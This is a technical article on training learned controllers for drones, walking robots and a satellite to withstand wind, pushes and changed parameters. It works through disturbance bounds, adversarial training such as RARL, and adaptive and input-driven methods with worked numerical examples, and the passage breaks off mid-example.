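# Making learned controllers robust to external disturbances: adversarial, adaptive and input-driven approaches

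## What disturbances are and why they endanger learned controllers

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a machine or a computer system. It receives measurements, such as joint angles, speeds or the length of a queue, and outputs the next command. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning instead of writing its rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts toward the actions that scored well. A disturbance is an influence on the controlled system that the controller does not choose, such as wind on a drone, a push against a walking robot, a heavier payload or a burst of jobs arriving at a server. A controller is robust to disturbances if the system stays safe and still does its task while they act. Training alone does not ensure this, because the network was trained under a limited set of conditions, nearly always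 in simulation, and its commands under other conditions can be poor or dangerous.

### The control loop and its mathematical form

Sensors measure the system, the controller computes an action from the measurement, motors carry the action out, and the sensors measure again. Between one measurement and the next the system moves partly because of the action and partly because of everything else that acts on it. The smallest model with all of these parts fits on one line:

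x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the deviation from the target at step t, u(t) is the correction and w(t) is the disturbance. For a drone that should hover over a mark, x is the distance it has drifted, u is the distance its rotors move it in one step, and w is the distance the wind moves it in the same step. If the drone is 3 meters off and the controller orders a correction of −3, a gust that pushes it 2 meters leaves it 2 meters off. The controller must choose u(t) before w(t) acts, so even a perfect correction of past drift leaves the newest gust uncorrected, unless an instrument measures the gust in advance. With no correction, a steady wind of 2 meters per step carries the drone 20 meters away in ten steps.

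Reinforcement learning uses a more general description, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix those probabilities, so that the earlier history adds nothing. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as (S, A, P, r, γ, s₀), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less and s₀ is the distribution of starting states. Training looks for the network weights θ that maximize the expected return:

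J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s(t), a(t)) ]

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) includes the disturbance w explicitly in the transition rule, P(s′ | s, a, w). The one-line system is the special case in which the next state is the sum of the three terms.

A hidden disturbance means that the controller's input is no longer a complete state in the Markov sense. If a steady wind blows and no sensor measures it, two identical readings can lead to different next states. Designers often respond by giving the network a short history of readings and commands, because the change between two readings, together with the command issued between them, carries information about whatever else is acting on the system.

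### Training in a simulator

Policy gradient methods are a common way to find good weights. (Papers on reinforcement learning call the controller a policy.) The program runs many episodes, each time adding some randomness to the actions. For every action it compares the return that followed with the return it had expected from that state, and then it changes the weights so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable. In its basic form the update follows this estimate:

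∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)) · (R(t) − b(s(t))) ]

π(a | s) is the probability that the controller picks action a in state s, R(t) is the return from step t onward, and b, the baseline, is the expected return. Luck enters the estimate along with merit. An episode can score well because the wind happened to be light, and the method then reinforces actions that had nothing to do with the score. Only averaging over many episodes removes this noise.

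Engineers train controllers in simulators because training takes so many trials. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the attitude (orientation in space) of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. The controller drives three reaction wheels, small flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the opposite way. The team set its training at 500 million time steps, or almost 16 years of flight at one command per second. Most early commands in such a run are bad, and in orbit a few bad commands can set a satellite spinning.

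No simulator matches the real machine exactly, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to work well within the range of conditions they were trained on and fail outside it. Domain randomization tries to make that range wide enough to include the real conditions. At the start of each simulated episode, the program randomly draws physical parameters, such as mass, friction or motor strength, from ranges set by engineers, and the same network is trained to earn reward under all of them. For InnoCube, the team varied the moment of inertia, a body's resistance to turning, by up to 15 percent on each axis, although their final estimate differed from the design model by at most 2.5 percent.

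How well this works depends on the chosen ranges, as Lee and Lee point out. If they are too narrow, the real machine falls outside them. If they are too wide, the network may learn commands that are tolerable across the whole range but not good in any part of it. A controller does not always fail outside its training range, however. On its first flight test, on 30 October 2025, InnoCube's controller ran under a torque limit of about 15 percent of what its wheels could deliver in training. The training had not included this restriction, but the controller still brought the satellite to within one degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds.

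### Forces, changed parameters and false readings

An external force, such as a gust or a shove, adds motion that the controller did not command. A changed physical parameter, such as a heavier load, an icy floor or a worn motor, alters how the machine responds to a command. A corrupted sensor reading leaves the machine unchanged but may cause the controller to compute a sensible action for the wrong state. Robustness to external disturbances concerns forces and changed parameters, but sensor faults also matter when a controller relies on measurements, especially measurements of the disturbance.

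*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated test tasks, sorts disturbances by whether they enter the control loop through the observation, the action or the environment. It divides those in the environment into internal shifts, such as a longer robot torso, and external disturbances, such as a change in wind or friction. The boundary between the two is a matter of convention, because friction is external like wind but enters the equations of motion as a coefficient, like mass.

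InnoCube's engineers had to deal with all of these at once. The satellite was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field exerts a torque on it, as on a compass needle. The torque is T = μ × B, where μ is the satellite's magnetic moment and B the field. On the worst axis, Djebko and colleagues estimated μ at 0.459 ampere square meters. One set of onboard coils can offset only about 0.35 ampere square meters, so part of the torque remains. For the later version of the controller, they widened the simulated error of this compensation from 10 to 25 percent. The uncertain parameter was the satellite's inertia. One gyroscope axis also had a constant error of 0.761 degrees per second, and in these tests the satellite's orientation was estimated only by summing gyroscope readings. Uncorrected, this error would have shifted the estimate by 76 degrees in 100 seconds. The team corrected it, but the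 one-degree result is still accuracy as measured by the gyroscopes, because there was no star tracker on board to check it.

Pinto and colleagues treat a wrong parameter as a force in disguise: unexpectedly high friction, for instance, amounts to an extra force at the contact points against the direction of motion. The one-line system makes clear what this translation does and where it needs care. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 80 percent of each correction. Then

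x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.8 u(t) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with w(t) = −0.2 u(t)

The equation has the same form as before, but the "disturbance" now grows with the controller's own commands. Engineers call a disturbance exogenous if, like a gust, its course does not depend on the controller's states or actions. The distinction matters when setting a limit on the disturbance's size. Engineers can estimate a gust's maximum from weather records, but the worn motor's equivalent force has a maximum only if the controller's corrections are limited.

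### Why a good average is not enough

Training maximizes expected return, which is an average. Suppose a robot must stay on its feet. Controller A earns 99 points in every episode and never falls. Controller B falls once in 110,000 episodes, earning nothing in that episode and 100 points in each of the others. B's average is 99.999, so the training objective ranks B above A.

The failure rate in this example comes from an experiment in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) with a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one in 110,000 episodes. The cause was an unlucky starting pose rather than a push, and the controller is old by the field's standards, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event, including a gust.

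Raising the penalty for a fall above roughly 110,000 points would put A ahead of B, but it would not put more falls into the training data. If each update of the weights uses 1,000 episodes, about 99 percent of B's updates contain no fall, so the gradient holds no direct information about how to avoid one. In the rare update that does contain a fall, that single accident changes the weights sharply. A disturbance that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the average, however large the penalty.

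Domain randomization does not remove the difficulty, since it also averages over the drawn parameters. Pinto and colleagues call that objective "risk neutral" and expect a large fraction of the controllers it produces to fail in a different environment. Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to gain confidence that a controller fails in fewer than a fraction ε of them. Even that many may not be enough. A controller that falls once in 110,000 episodes on average has a 37 percent chance of completing 110,000 test episodes without a fall. The rare failure need not involve a violent disturbance, since small, well-timed ones can also topple a walking robot.

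### What a failure can cost

The harm from one bad episode depends on the machine. An overloaded server delays or drops jobs. A satellite that loses its orientation can no longer point its antennas and sensors. On InnoCube, monitoring software limits this risk by shutting off the learned controller and putting the satellite in a safe idle state if, for example, it turns faster than 20 degrees per second. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents the flight as proof that AI works reliably in safety-critical missions, but a series of maneuvers on one small satellite, under a time limit of 15 minutes, is too little evidence for that claim.

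A standing two-legged robot has no comparable idle state. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure for a robot arm, can therefore make such a robot fall. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group on humanoids at the IEEE, the engineers' association, has named tipping over as their main safety problem.

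Learned controllers already keep such robots upright. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the one in Digit, a humanoid for warehouse and factory work. The controller is a network of fewer than one million parameters that trained for decades of simulated time within three or four days and then ran on the robot without further training. The company writes, "Above all, the robot must never fall", and calls the network an "always on" safety layer. This is a developer's account of its own product, and Jonathan Hurst, Agility's chief technical figure, has been more guarded in public. He answered "Not reliably" when asked for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) whether Digit could handle any set of stairs or any doorway.

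There are few records of humanoid robots injuring people. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that larger humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and that manufacturers knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. At a show in Shaanxi in March, a spinning Unitree robot struck a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026), though the newspaper doesn't attribute the blow to a disturbance or a learned controller. The case for caution rests more on the robots' weight and their need to balance constantly than on past injuries.

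### Three approaches

The adversarial approach trains the controller together with an adversary, usually a second network, that learns to apply the most harmful disturbance within a set limit. In Pinto and colleagues' version, the adversary applies forces to chosen points on a simulated robot and loses whatever reward the controller gains.

In the adaptive approach, the controller infers the current conditions from recent behavior, for instance by comparing the motion a command should have produced with the motion that followed. It then adjusts its commands while it runs, so a robot pushes harder when it is under a heavy load.

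In the input-driven approach, engineers treat the disturbance as an input they can measure or record, such as wind speed or job arrival times. They give that information to the controller during operation, to the training procedure, or to both.

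## Describing the disturbance before choosing an approach

The right approach for a machine depends largely on the disturbance, and engineers can learn a lot about it before they train anything. Six questions cover most of what they can learn, though the last five hardly matter if the answer to the first is no.

### Can the actuators counter it?

Actuators are the parts that carry out commands, such as motors and rotors, and a machine's actuator authority is the largest correction they can deliver. In the one-line system, suppose the rotors can move the drone at most 1.5 meters per step. In a steady wind of 2 meters per step, the drone drifts half a meter every step however well its controller is trained, and after 20 steps it is 10 meters from its mark. The engineers need stronger motors or a lighter load, or they have to keep the drone on the ground in such wind.

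A gust stronger than the drone's largest correction, u_max, can be harmless if it is short. If a gust of strength w lasts k steps, a drone that starts on target drifts k(w − u_max) meters and returns when the wind drops. If deviations of up to 3 meters are safe, the drone in the example can withstand the 2-meter gust for six steps. Engineers therefore need to know how long a disturbance lasts as well as how strong it is.

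### How large can it get?

A robustness guarantee holds only for disturbances up to the disturbance bound W, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for W.

Logs are the easiest source, but the largest value in a log usually underestimates the worst disturbance the controller will face. If wind conditions in different years are independent and identically distributed, the strongest gust in n + 1 years is equally likely to occur in any of them, so the next year exceeds the maximum from n years of logs with probability 1/(n + 1). With nine years of logs, there is a 10 percent chance that the tenth year brings a stronger gust than any recorded.

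Engineers can also fit a probability distribution to the data and extrapolate. Letson, Barthelmie and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing wind gusts in complex terrain*, analyzed 64 days of wind from nine masts in the hills of eastern Portugal. They defined a gust as the highest three-second average within ten minutes. About 60 meters above the ground, the 99th percentile of these gusts was between 13.2 and 17.1 meters per second, depending on the mast. The Weibull distribution, a common choice in wind engineering, gave values that were too low, while the lognormal distribution gave values that were too high, which is the safer error. A curve can fit most of the data well and still miss the tail, so extreme-value methods fit only the largest observations, such as yearly maxima. Even with an accurate 99th percentile, a drone flying in such wind should expect about one stronger gust every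 17 hours, or roughly a hundred ten-minute periods.

Official gust models are a third source. The Dryden spectrum describes turbulence as random fluctuation and specifies how much of it is slow and how much is fast. Simulation software, such as the block in MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)*, filters random noise to produce a wind record with that spectrum. An older manual for the same software, *Aerospace Blockset*, equates light, moderate and severe turbulence with winds of 15, 30 and 45 knots (8, 15 and 23 meters per second) at a height of 20 feet. The wind record has no built-in maximum, so the designer has to choose a cut-off and justify it. For example, Gaussian noise exceeds a cut-off of three standard deviations 0.27 percent of the time.

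The Dryden model also fits small drones poorly. MathWorks restricts it to winds that are small relative to the aircraft's ground speed, which is zero for a hovering drone. The model also leaves out wind shear and terrain roughness. Mohamed, Marino and colleagues (2022) report in *Gusts Encountered by Flying Vehicles in Proximity to Buildings* that the air near buildings breaks the model's core assumptions. They found almost no certification rules for flying through such air.

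Aircraft certification also uses a discrete gust, a single smooth bump in the wind. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Gust and turbulence loads* (2014) defines its shape as

U(s) = (U_ds / 2) · (1 − cos(πs/H)), for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2H

Here s is the distance the airplane has flown into the gust, U_ds is the peak gust speed, and H is the distance at which the gust peaks. The current online edition, eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, sets a reference speed of 56 feet per second (17.1 meters per second) at sea level and requires testing values of H from 30 to 350 feet (about 9 to 107 meters). Dividing H by the flight speed gives the rise time. An airliner flying at 200 meters per second reaches the peak of the shortest gust in 0.05 seconds, while a drone flying at 15 meters per second takes 0.6 seconds.

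These numbers are for large transport airplanes. Even among these, according to the special conditions in *Airworthiness standards*, US regulators treated the Airbus A380's size as "novel or unusual" for the discrete-gust rule. A four-kilogram drone differs much more from the airplanes the rule was written for.

The adversarial approach suits disturbances with a well-supported bound within the actuators' authority, because engineers must set a limit on the adversary. Adaptive and input-driven controllers can be trained without such a bound, but any guarantee for them also requires W.

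### How fast does it change?

Sensor noise makes a single reading unreliable, so an adaptive controller has to combine several. Averaging n independent readings cuts the random error by a factor of √n, but an average over a window of T seconds lags a steadily rising disturbance by T/2 seconds. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off between lag and noise in flight controllers that estimate the wind's force directly. In the paper's experiments, the lag limited how well such controllers flew in strong wind.

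A payload or a worn motor stays the same for a whole flight, so taking half a second to infer it does little harm. But if a gust peaks within that half second, the estimate still lags behind the gust when the force is greatest. The controller then needs a direct measurement of the gust, or training that prepared it for the worst case.

The actuators also take time to respond. According to Mohamed and colleagues, a conventional fixed-wing drone flying at 10 meters per second typically needs 0.52 seconds from sensing to actuation. A better estimate of the disturbance may therefore not be enough on its own.

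### Can a sensor catch it in time?

Wind is harder to measure than the weight of a parcel, which staff can check before takeoff, or the number of jobs arriving at a server. Most multirotor drones infer wind from their own unplanned motion, so they can't detect a gust until it has pushed them (Simon, Ren and colleagues, 2022, *FlowDrone*). Pitot tubes, the pressure probes that measure airspeed on airplanes, can take seconds to settle. *FlowDrone* instead uses tiny heated platinum ribbons that cool as air flows past, with a delay below 2 milliseconds.

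However, the delay that matters is the time between a gust arriving and the motors responding. Simon and colleagues ran their controller at 40 commands per second, so a new reading could wait up to 25 milliseconds for the next command. They also fed the controller the highest reading from the past 0.1 seconds. This filter adds no delay when a gust rises, but it can delay detection of a falling gust by 0.1 seconds.

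A sensor on a drone's body detects a gust only when it arrives. Earlier detection requires a probe that sticks out in front, and at 15 meters per second, a probe 30 centimeters ahead gives only 20 milliseconds of warning. Readings that come too late for the controller can still be useful in training, where a record of the disturbance helps distinguish good actions from those that succeeded by luck.

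### Does the controller influence it?

The force that wind exerts on a drone depends on the drone's speed relative to the air, so the force is not exogenous, although the wind speed is. O'Connell and colleagues note that the drone, its rotor airflow and the wind all interact. Near the ground, a drone's own downwash changes its lift, and the controller determines how low the drone flies. Similarly, a self-driving car that edges into a lane can cause the driver behind it to brake.

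Whether a disturbance reacts to the controller determines how engineers can use recordings of it. They can replay a wind record against any number of new controllers, but a recorded driver brakes at the same moment whether or not the new controller edges in, while a real driver might react. The main theorem behind the input-driven approach also requires the disturbance to be independent of the controller's states and actions.

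Sometimes choosing a better variable solves the problem. For example, engineers can record wind velocity and let the simulator compute the force. Even then, the drone's route and speed determine which gusts it meets. Mohamed and colleagues used simulated airflow over a roof to calculate what a drone would experience as it crossed the edge. Its airspeed rose by about 50 percent in 0.25 seconds when it flew at 5 meters per second, and by 25 percent in 0.11 seconds when it flew through the same air at 15 meters per second.

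### Will deployment resemble training?

All three approaches depend on the conditions in the training data. An adversary that can only push a simulated robot cannot expose it to ice. In *RMA*, a study of an adaptive walking robot, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) write that training should cover whatever the robot will meet in the real world. They trained it with payloads of up to 6 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5. Their simulated tests used somewhat wider ranges, with payloads of up to 7 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.04 to 6.0.

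A builder can make the same comparison line by line, using field data instead of the test ranges. The comparison should cover the shape of the disturbance as well as its size. Simon and colleagues modeled their training gusts on the laboratory fans they later used for testing, and in simulation the wind always blew from one direction. This is a fair test of the sensor's value but weak evidence of how well the system would work on a city street. Where the training disturbances don't match the field data, engineers can widen the training ranges, collect data under easy conditions first, or add a safety filter, which changes an action when it could take the system out of the safe region.

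### A delivery drone in gusty wind

Mohamed and colleagues used a 4-kilogram delivery quadrotor, which weighs 39 newtons, for their calculations. We assume that its rotors can produce thrust equal to twice its weight, that it presents 0.1 square meters to the wind with its parcel, and that its drag coefficient C is 1. A builder would replace these three values with measurements.

For the gust, take 17.1 meters per second, the highest of the 99th percentiles from the Portuguese masts. It happens to match the reference speed in the certification rule. With an air density ρ of 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter, the drag equation gives

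F = ½ ρ C A v² = ½ × 1.225 × 1 × 0.1 × 17.1² ≈ 17.9 newtons

To keep the drone in place, the rotors must supply 39.2 newtons upward to support its weight and 17.9 newtons sideways to counter the wind. The drone tilts by about 25 degrees and needs √(39.2² + 17.9²) ≈ 43 newtons of thrust, out of 78 available. At full thrust it could hold its position in a wind of 33 meters per second.

That result is too optimistic, because the calculation covers only a steady, horizontal wind, and air near a building also moves up and down. Simon and colleagues put the maximum safe wind for a typical multirotor at about 20 miles per hour, or 9 meters per second. In the rooftop simulation, the wind approaching the building averaged just 3 meters per second, which would put 0.6 newtons of drag on the hovering drone. Yet for a drone crossing the roof edge at 5 meters per second, Mohamed and colleagues calculated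 that rotor thrust would vary by more than 0.8 times the hover thrust, or over 31 newtons. The drone has 39 newtons of thrust beyond what it needs to hover, but would have only 20 if its maximum thrust were 1.5 times its weight. The 31-newton figure is rough because the team's model treats a single rotor and ignores how the drone would move, but a builder who checks only horizontal drag can badly overestimate the margin.

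The rise time also depends on the place. On the Portuguese masts, Letson and colleagues measured a median rise time of 23 to 24 seconds. The fastest 1 percent of gusts took about 4 seconds, although the data were averaged over three seconds, so quicker rises would not show up. An estimator like the one in Kumar and colleagues' robot needs about half a second of history. When the wind climbs from 9.3 to 17.1 meters per second, the drag on the drone grows by 12.6 newtons. That increase of 7.8 meters per second is the largest 99th percentile on the masts for a gust's excess over the mean. If the climb takes 4 seconds and the drone does not adjust for the first half second, it drifts about 1 centimeter in that time. If the whole increase comes at once, it drifts 39 centimeters and is moving at 1.6 meters per second when the correction starts.

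The adaptive approach therefore has time to work in open air, but at the roof edge the rise takes 0.25 seconds or less, which is too fast for the estimator. The certification rule would not have revealed this because its shortest gust builds up over 9 meters, while the drone crosses the sharp layer of air at the roof edge in less than 2 meters.

### From answers to approaches

| Question | Answer | What it favors |
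|---|---|---|
| Can the actuators counter it? | No, or only briefly | Stronger actuators or tighter operating limits before any training |
| How large can it get? | The data support a bound within the actuators' authority | Adversarial approach, with the adversary limited to that bound |
| | Nobody can defend a bound | Adaptive or input-driven approach, with a safety filter and no claim of a guarantee |
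| How fast does it change? | Much more slowly than the controller can infer it | Adaptive approach |
| | As fast or faster | Input-driven approach if a sensor is quick enough, otherwise adversarial |
| Can a sensor catch it in time? | Yes | Input-driven approach, with the reading as an input to the controller |
| | Only afterwards, in a log | Input-driven approach in training only |
| Does the controller influence it? | No | Recordings replayed in training |
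| | Yes | A simulator in which the disturbance reacts, or an adversary that observes the system |
| Will deployment resemble training? | Yes | Whichever approach the other answers favor |
| | No | Wider training ranges, cautious first operation and a safety filter |

The rows can favor different approaches. At the roof edge, the gust is too fast to infer but a hot-wire sensor is fast enough to measure it, so the speed and measurement rows favor the input-driven approach. But Simon and colleagues validated their sensor in a wind tunnel at 1.3 to 5.0 meters per second and flew it in gusts of 5 meters per second. At 17 meters per second, both the reading and the network's response to it would be untested. A careful builder would use the reading within the tested range and keep the drone away from roof edges in stronger wind until new tests extend that range.

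Merging into traffic creates a different conflict for a self-driving car. Its cameras and radar measure the neighboring car's position almost at once, which favors the input-driven approach. But the neighbor reacts to the merging car, and replayed recordings can't reproduce those reactions, so the controller would learn the wrong behavior from them. Engineers can treat operation and training separately by giving the controller the measurements on the road and training it in a simulator with drivers who react to it. An adversary can control some of those drivers, with tire grip naturally limiting how hard they brake.

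## Training against an adversary that applies the worst disturbance

The adversarial approach grew out of H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that treats the disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For the one-line system, we can solve this game by hand, and the solution shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a controller.

### The worst case on the one-line system

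Suppose each step costs x² + u², so that drift and effort both count against the controller. Take controllers of the form u = −kx, where the gain k is the share of the drift that the controller corrects in one step. The system then follows

x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t)

An engineer who wants a low average cost might model the wind as white noise, meaning independent random pushes with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance V of the drift settles where V = (1 − k)²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(k(2 − k)). The average cost per step is (1 + k²)V, or

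(1 + k²) / (k(2 − k))

This is smallest where k² + k − 1 = 0. The solution is k = 0.618, and the cost is 1.618 per step.

H-infinity control makes no assumption about the wind's statistics. It compares the total cost with the disturbance energy, Σw², for a drone that starts on target, and looks for the gain with the lowest worst-case ratio between the two. (The H-infinity norm is the square root of that worst-case ratio.) For gains between 0 and 1, a short argument gives the ratio. Write ‖x‖ for √Σx². The equation above implies ‖x‖ ≤ (1 − k)‖x‖ + ‖w‖, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖w‖/k. Because the total cost is (1 + k²)‖x‖²,

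total cost ≤ (1 + 1/k²) · Σw²

The controller with the best average, k = 0.618, has a ratio of 3.618, and its worst disturbance is a steady wind. A constant push of 1 holds the drone 1.618 off target, where each step costs 1.618² × (1 + 0.618²) = 3.618, so a long enough push gets arbitrarily close to that ratio.

Raising the gain k lowers the ratio until k reaches 1, where the ratio is 2. Above 1, the controller overcorrects, so pushes that alternate in direction become the worst case and the ratio rises again. At k = 1, the controller cancels all past drift in a single step, so x(t+1) = w(t) and every push w adds a penalty of 2w², regardless of the other pushes.

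| Cost per step | Gain 0.618 | Gain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| White noise with variance 1 | 1.618 | 2 |
| Constant push of 1 | 3.618 | 2 |
| Push alternating between +1 and −1 | 0.724 | 2 |

Under random wind, a controller with gain 1 has a 24 percent higher cost than one with gain 0.618, and it has almost three times the cost under alternating gusts. Under a steady wind, its cost is 45 percent lower.

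Designers reach the gains in between by putting a price λ on disturbance energy. The game is then

min over controllers, max over disturbances: Σ (x² + u² − λw²)

and its solution satisfies k² + k = λ/(λ − 1). At a very high price the right-hand side is 1, which gives the gain of 0.618 again. At λ = 3 the gain is 0.823, and as λ falls toward 2 it tends to 1. Below 2, harder pushes always earn the adversary more than they cost, whatever the gain, and the game has no solution.

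### From known models to learned adversaries

This calculation needs a linear system with a known equation. Robust Markov decision processes extend the worst-case idea to systems with a finite list of states. Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, published efficient algorithms for them in 2005. Instead of one transition rule, the designer supplies an uncertainty set U(s, a), a range of possible probabilities for the next state. The algorithm computes the value of each state as

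V(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

If wind records put the chance of a gust between 1 and 3 percent, the minimum uses 3 percent wherever a gust would do harm. In the basic version, the minimum is taken separately for each state and action, so an unknown payload can count as heavy in one state and light in the next. Because a real parcel's weight stays the same, the resulting controller can be more cautious than necessary.

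Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, identify two further obstacles: it is often unclear how to obtain the uncertainty set, and the theory covers tables of states and linear approximations but not neural networks.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2005, removes the need for a model by learning the disturbance. A "disturber" trains alongside the controller, while a critic estimates how well the controller is performing. Pinto and colleagues scaled this idea up with deep networks in 2017. Most later work starts from their method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL).

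### How RARL works and what it achieved

In RARL both networks observe the state at each step. The controller μ chooses an action a(t) and the adversary ν chooses forces w(t). Since the adversary loses whatever the controller gains, training aims at

max over μ, min over ν: E[ Σ r(s(t), a(t), w(t)) ]

The adversary isn't penalized for using large forces, so engineers limit their size instead. Pinto and colleagues connect this limit to conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share of outcomes. Raising the limit shifts training toward worse outcomes, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers give no formula relating the limit to the share, so engineers can't calculate one from the other.

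The algorithm freezes the adversary network and improves the controller network over several updates, then freezes the controller and improves the adversary, and repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because a controller trained against a fixed adversary could learn to withstand only that adversary's disturbances.

Engineers also choose where the forces act, so they can target a machine's weak points. Pinto and colleagues used five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their adversaries pushed the middle of a pole balanced on a cart, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a walker, the torso and feet of a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and the center of a swimmer. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would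 have been less effective, because the controller could have slowed the cart. When the hopper stood on the ground, the adversary learned to push against gravity, which reduced the foot's grip much as a slippery surface would.

The team trained 50 controllers per task from different random seeds and first tested them without any disturbance. Both methods solved the pole task easily, and RARL had the higher mean score on the other four. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from seed to seed. The two methods' best single controllers were closer in score. RARL's best scored 5444 on HalfCheetah, against 5093 for ordinary training, and 5854 against 5418 on the walker, but slightly lower on Hopper, at 3590 against 3614.

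For the mass and friction tests, the team trained every controller at one standard setting, then changed the robot's mass, the floor's friction or both. The ordinary controllers' scores fell sharply when friction differed from its training value, while RARL's controllers kept more of their score over most combinations. This supports the idea that forces applied during training can substitute for wrong parameters. However, the ordinary controllers were an easy comparison because they had trained with neither disturbances nor varied parameters.

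Lee and Lee later added domain randomization to such a comparison. They balanced a pole on a cart under fifteen combinations of pole and cart mass and measured cost, where lower is better. In its worst combination, domain randomization had a cost of 11.8, ordinary training 19.4 and RARL 21.9. Domain randomization had an advantage because the randomized masses covered the tested ones, but a builder who knows which parameters will change can give it the same advantage.

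Pinto and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each finished controller, a test that can be used on any controller. RARL's controllers withstood these adversaries better, as expected, since they had trained against similar ones.

### An adversary too strong to learn against

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task. A steady wind too strong for the rotors to counter, for example, carries the drone away. Every episode then ends badly whatever the controller does, so comparing episodes gives the algorithm almost no information about which actions were better.

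The adversary and controller can be mismatched even with a reasonable force limit. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that for systems that are hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. One well-placed push is enough to topple a pole, but the controller must give a good command at every step to keep it upright. The adversary therefore learns faster and fills the training data with falls, which can leave the controller less robust than before. Zhai and colleagues add a stability constraint from control theory to the training, which requires extra tuning and computation according to Lee and Lee.

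Tessler and colleagues limit the adversary by giving it a share of the controller's own commands. They define two versions, each with a single parameter α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α at each step, which resembles an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the machine always carries out a blend:

executed action = (1 − α) · controller's action + α · adversary's action

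Mixing the adversary's action with the controller's resembles a constant interfering force, such as extra weight. With α = 0.1 and a drone that can correct 1.5 meters per step, the adversary contributes at most 0.15 meters and the controller keeps 1.35, so the adversary can't overpower it. However, the drone can correct for a real wind of 1 meter per step, which is almost seven times as strong as any disturbance in this training. The adversary also acts only through the motors, so it can't push a machine in any direction the machine can't push itself. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover every kind of worst case.

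Tessler and colleagues show that the probabilistic version is a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set follows from α alone, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. They also prove that an alternating algorithm converges to the solution. In each round, it finds the best controller against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η toward its own best reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds if η = 1 and at most about 690 if η = 0.1. The proof assumes exact computation, and they call the method a heuristic when it is used with neural networks.

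They tuned it on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, and tested it on masses not used in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in the settings could radically change the noisy version's performance. With the chosen settings, both versions beat ordinary training in most of the MuJoCo tasks, even without a disturbance. The main exception was again a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. One explanation they offer is that α was too large for that task. Lee and Lee also found that the probabilistic version did worse on their own version of the task. With α = 0.1 and no disturbance, its cost was 4.24, compared with 8.17 for the noisy version and 0.61 for ordinary training.

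In the one-line system, the more robust gain had the higher average cost because the other gain, 0.618, is the exact optimum for white noise. A neural network, however, rarely reaches its optimum, and an adversary can help it get closer by forcing it to try unfamiliar states. Tessler and colleagues found evidence of this on Hopper, where the probabilistic version beat ordinary training even after they had removed the random noise that normally makes a controller explore. The better scores without disturbance may therefore reflect better exploration, which engineers could get in other ways.

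Later work has strengthened the theory. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the probabilistic version. In the worst case, this algorithm needs the least training data possible, up to minor factors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates and improves each successive controller against its optimal adversary, and reports greater robustness to disturbed actions on several continuous control tasks.

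### When alternating updates destabilize the system

Training in turns can fail even with exact gradients and no neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied RARL's alternating scheme to linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could calculate the right answer. One of their examples has a single state:

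x(t+1) = 2.7 x(t) − 0.45 u(t) − 0.15 w(t), with u = −Kx

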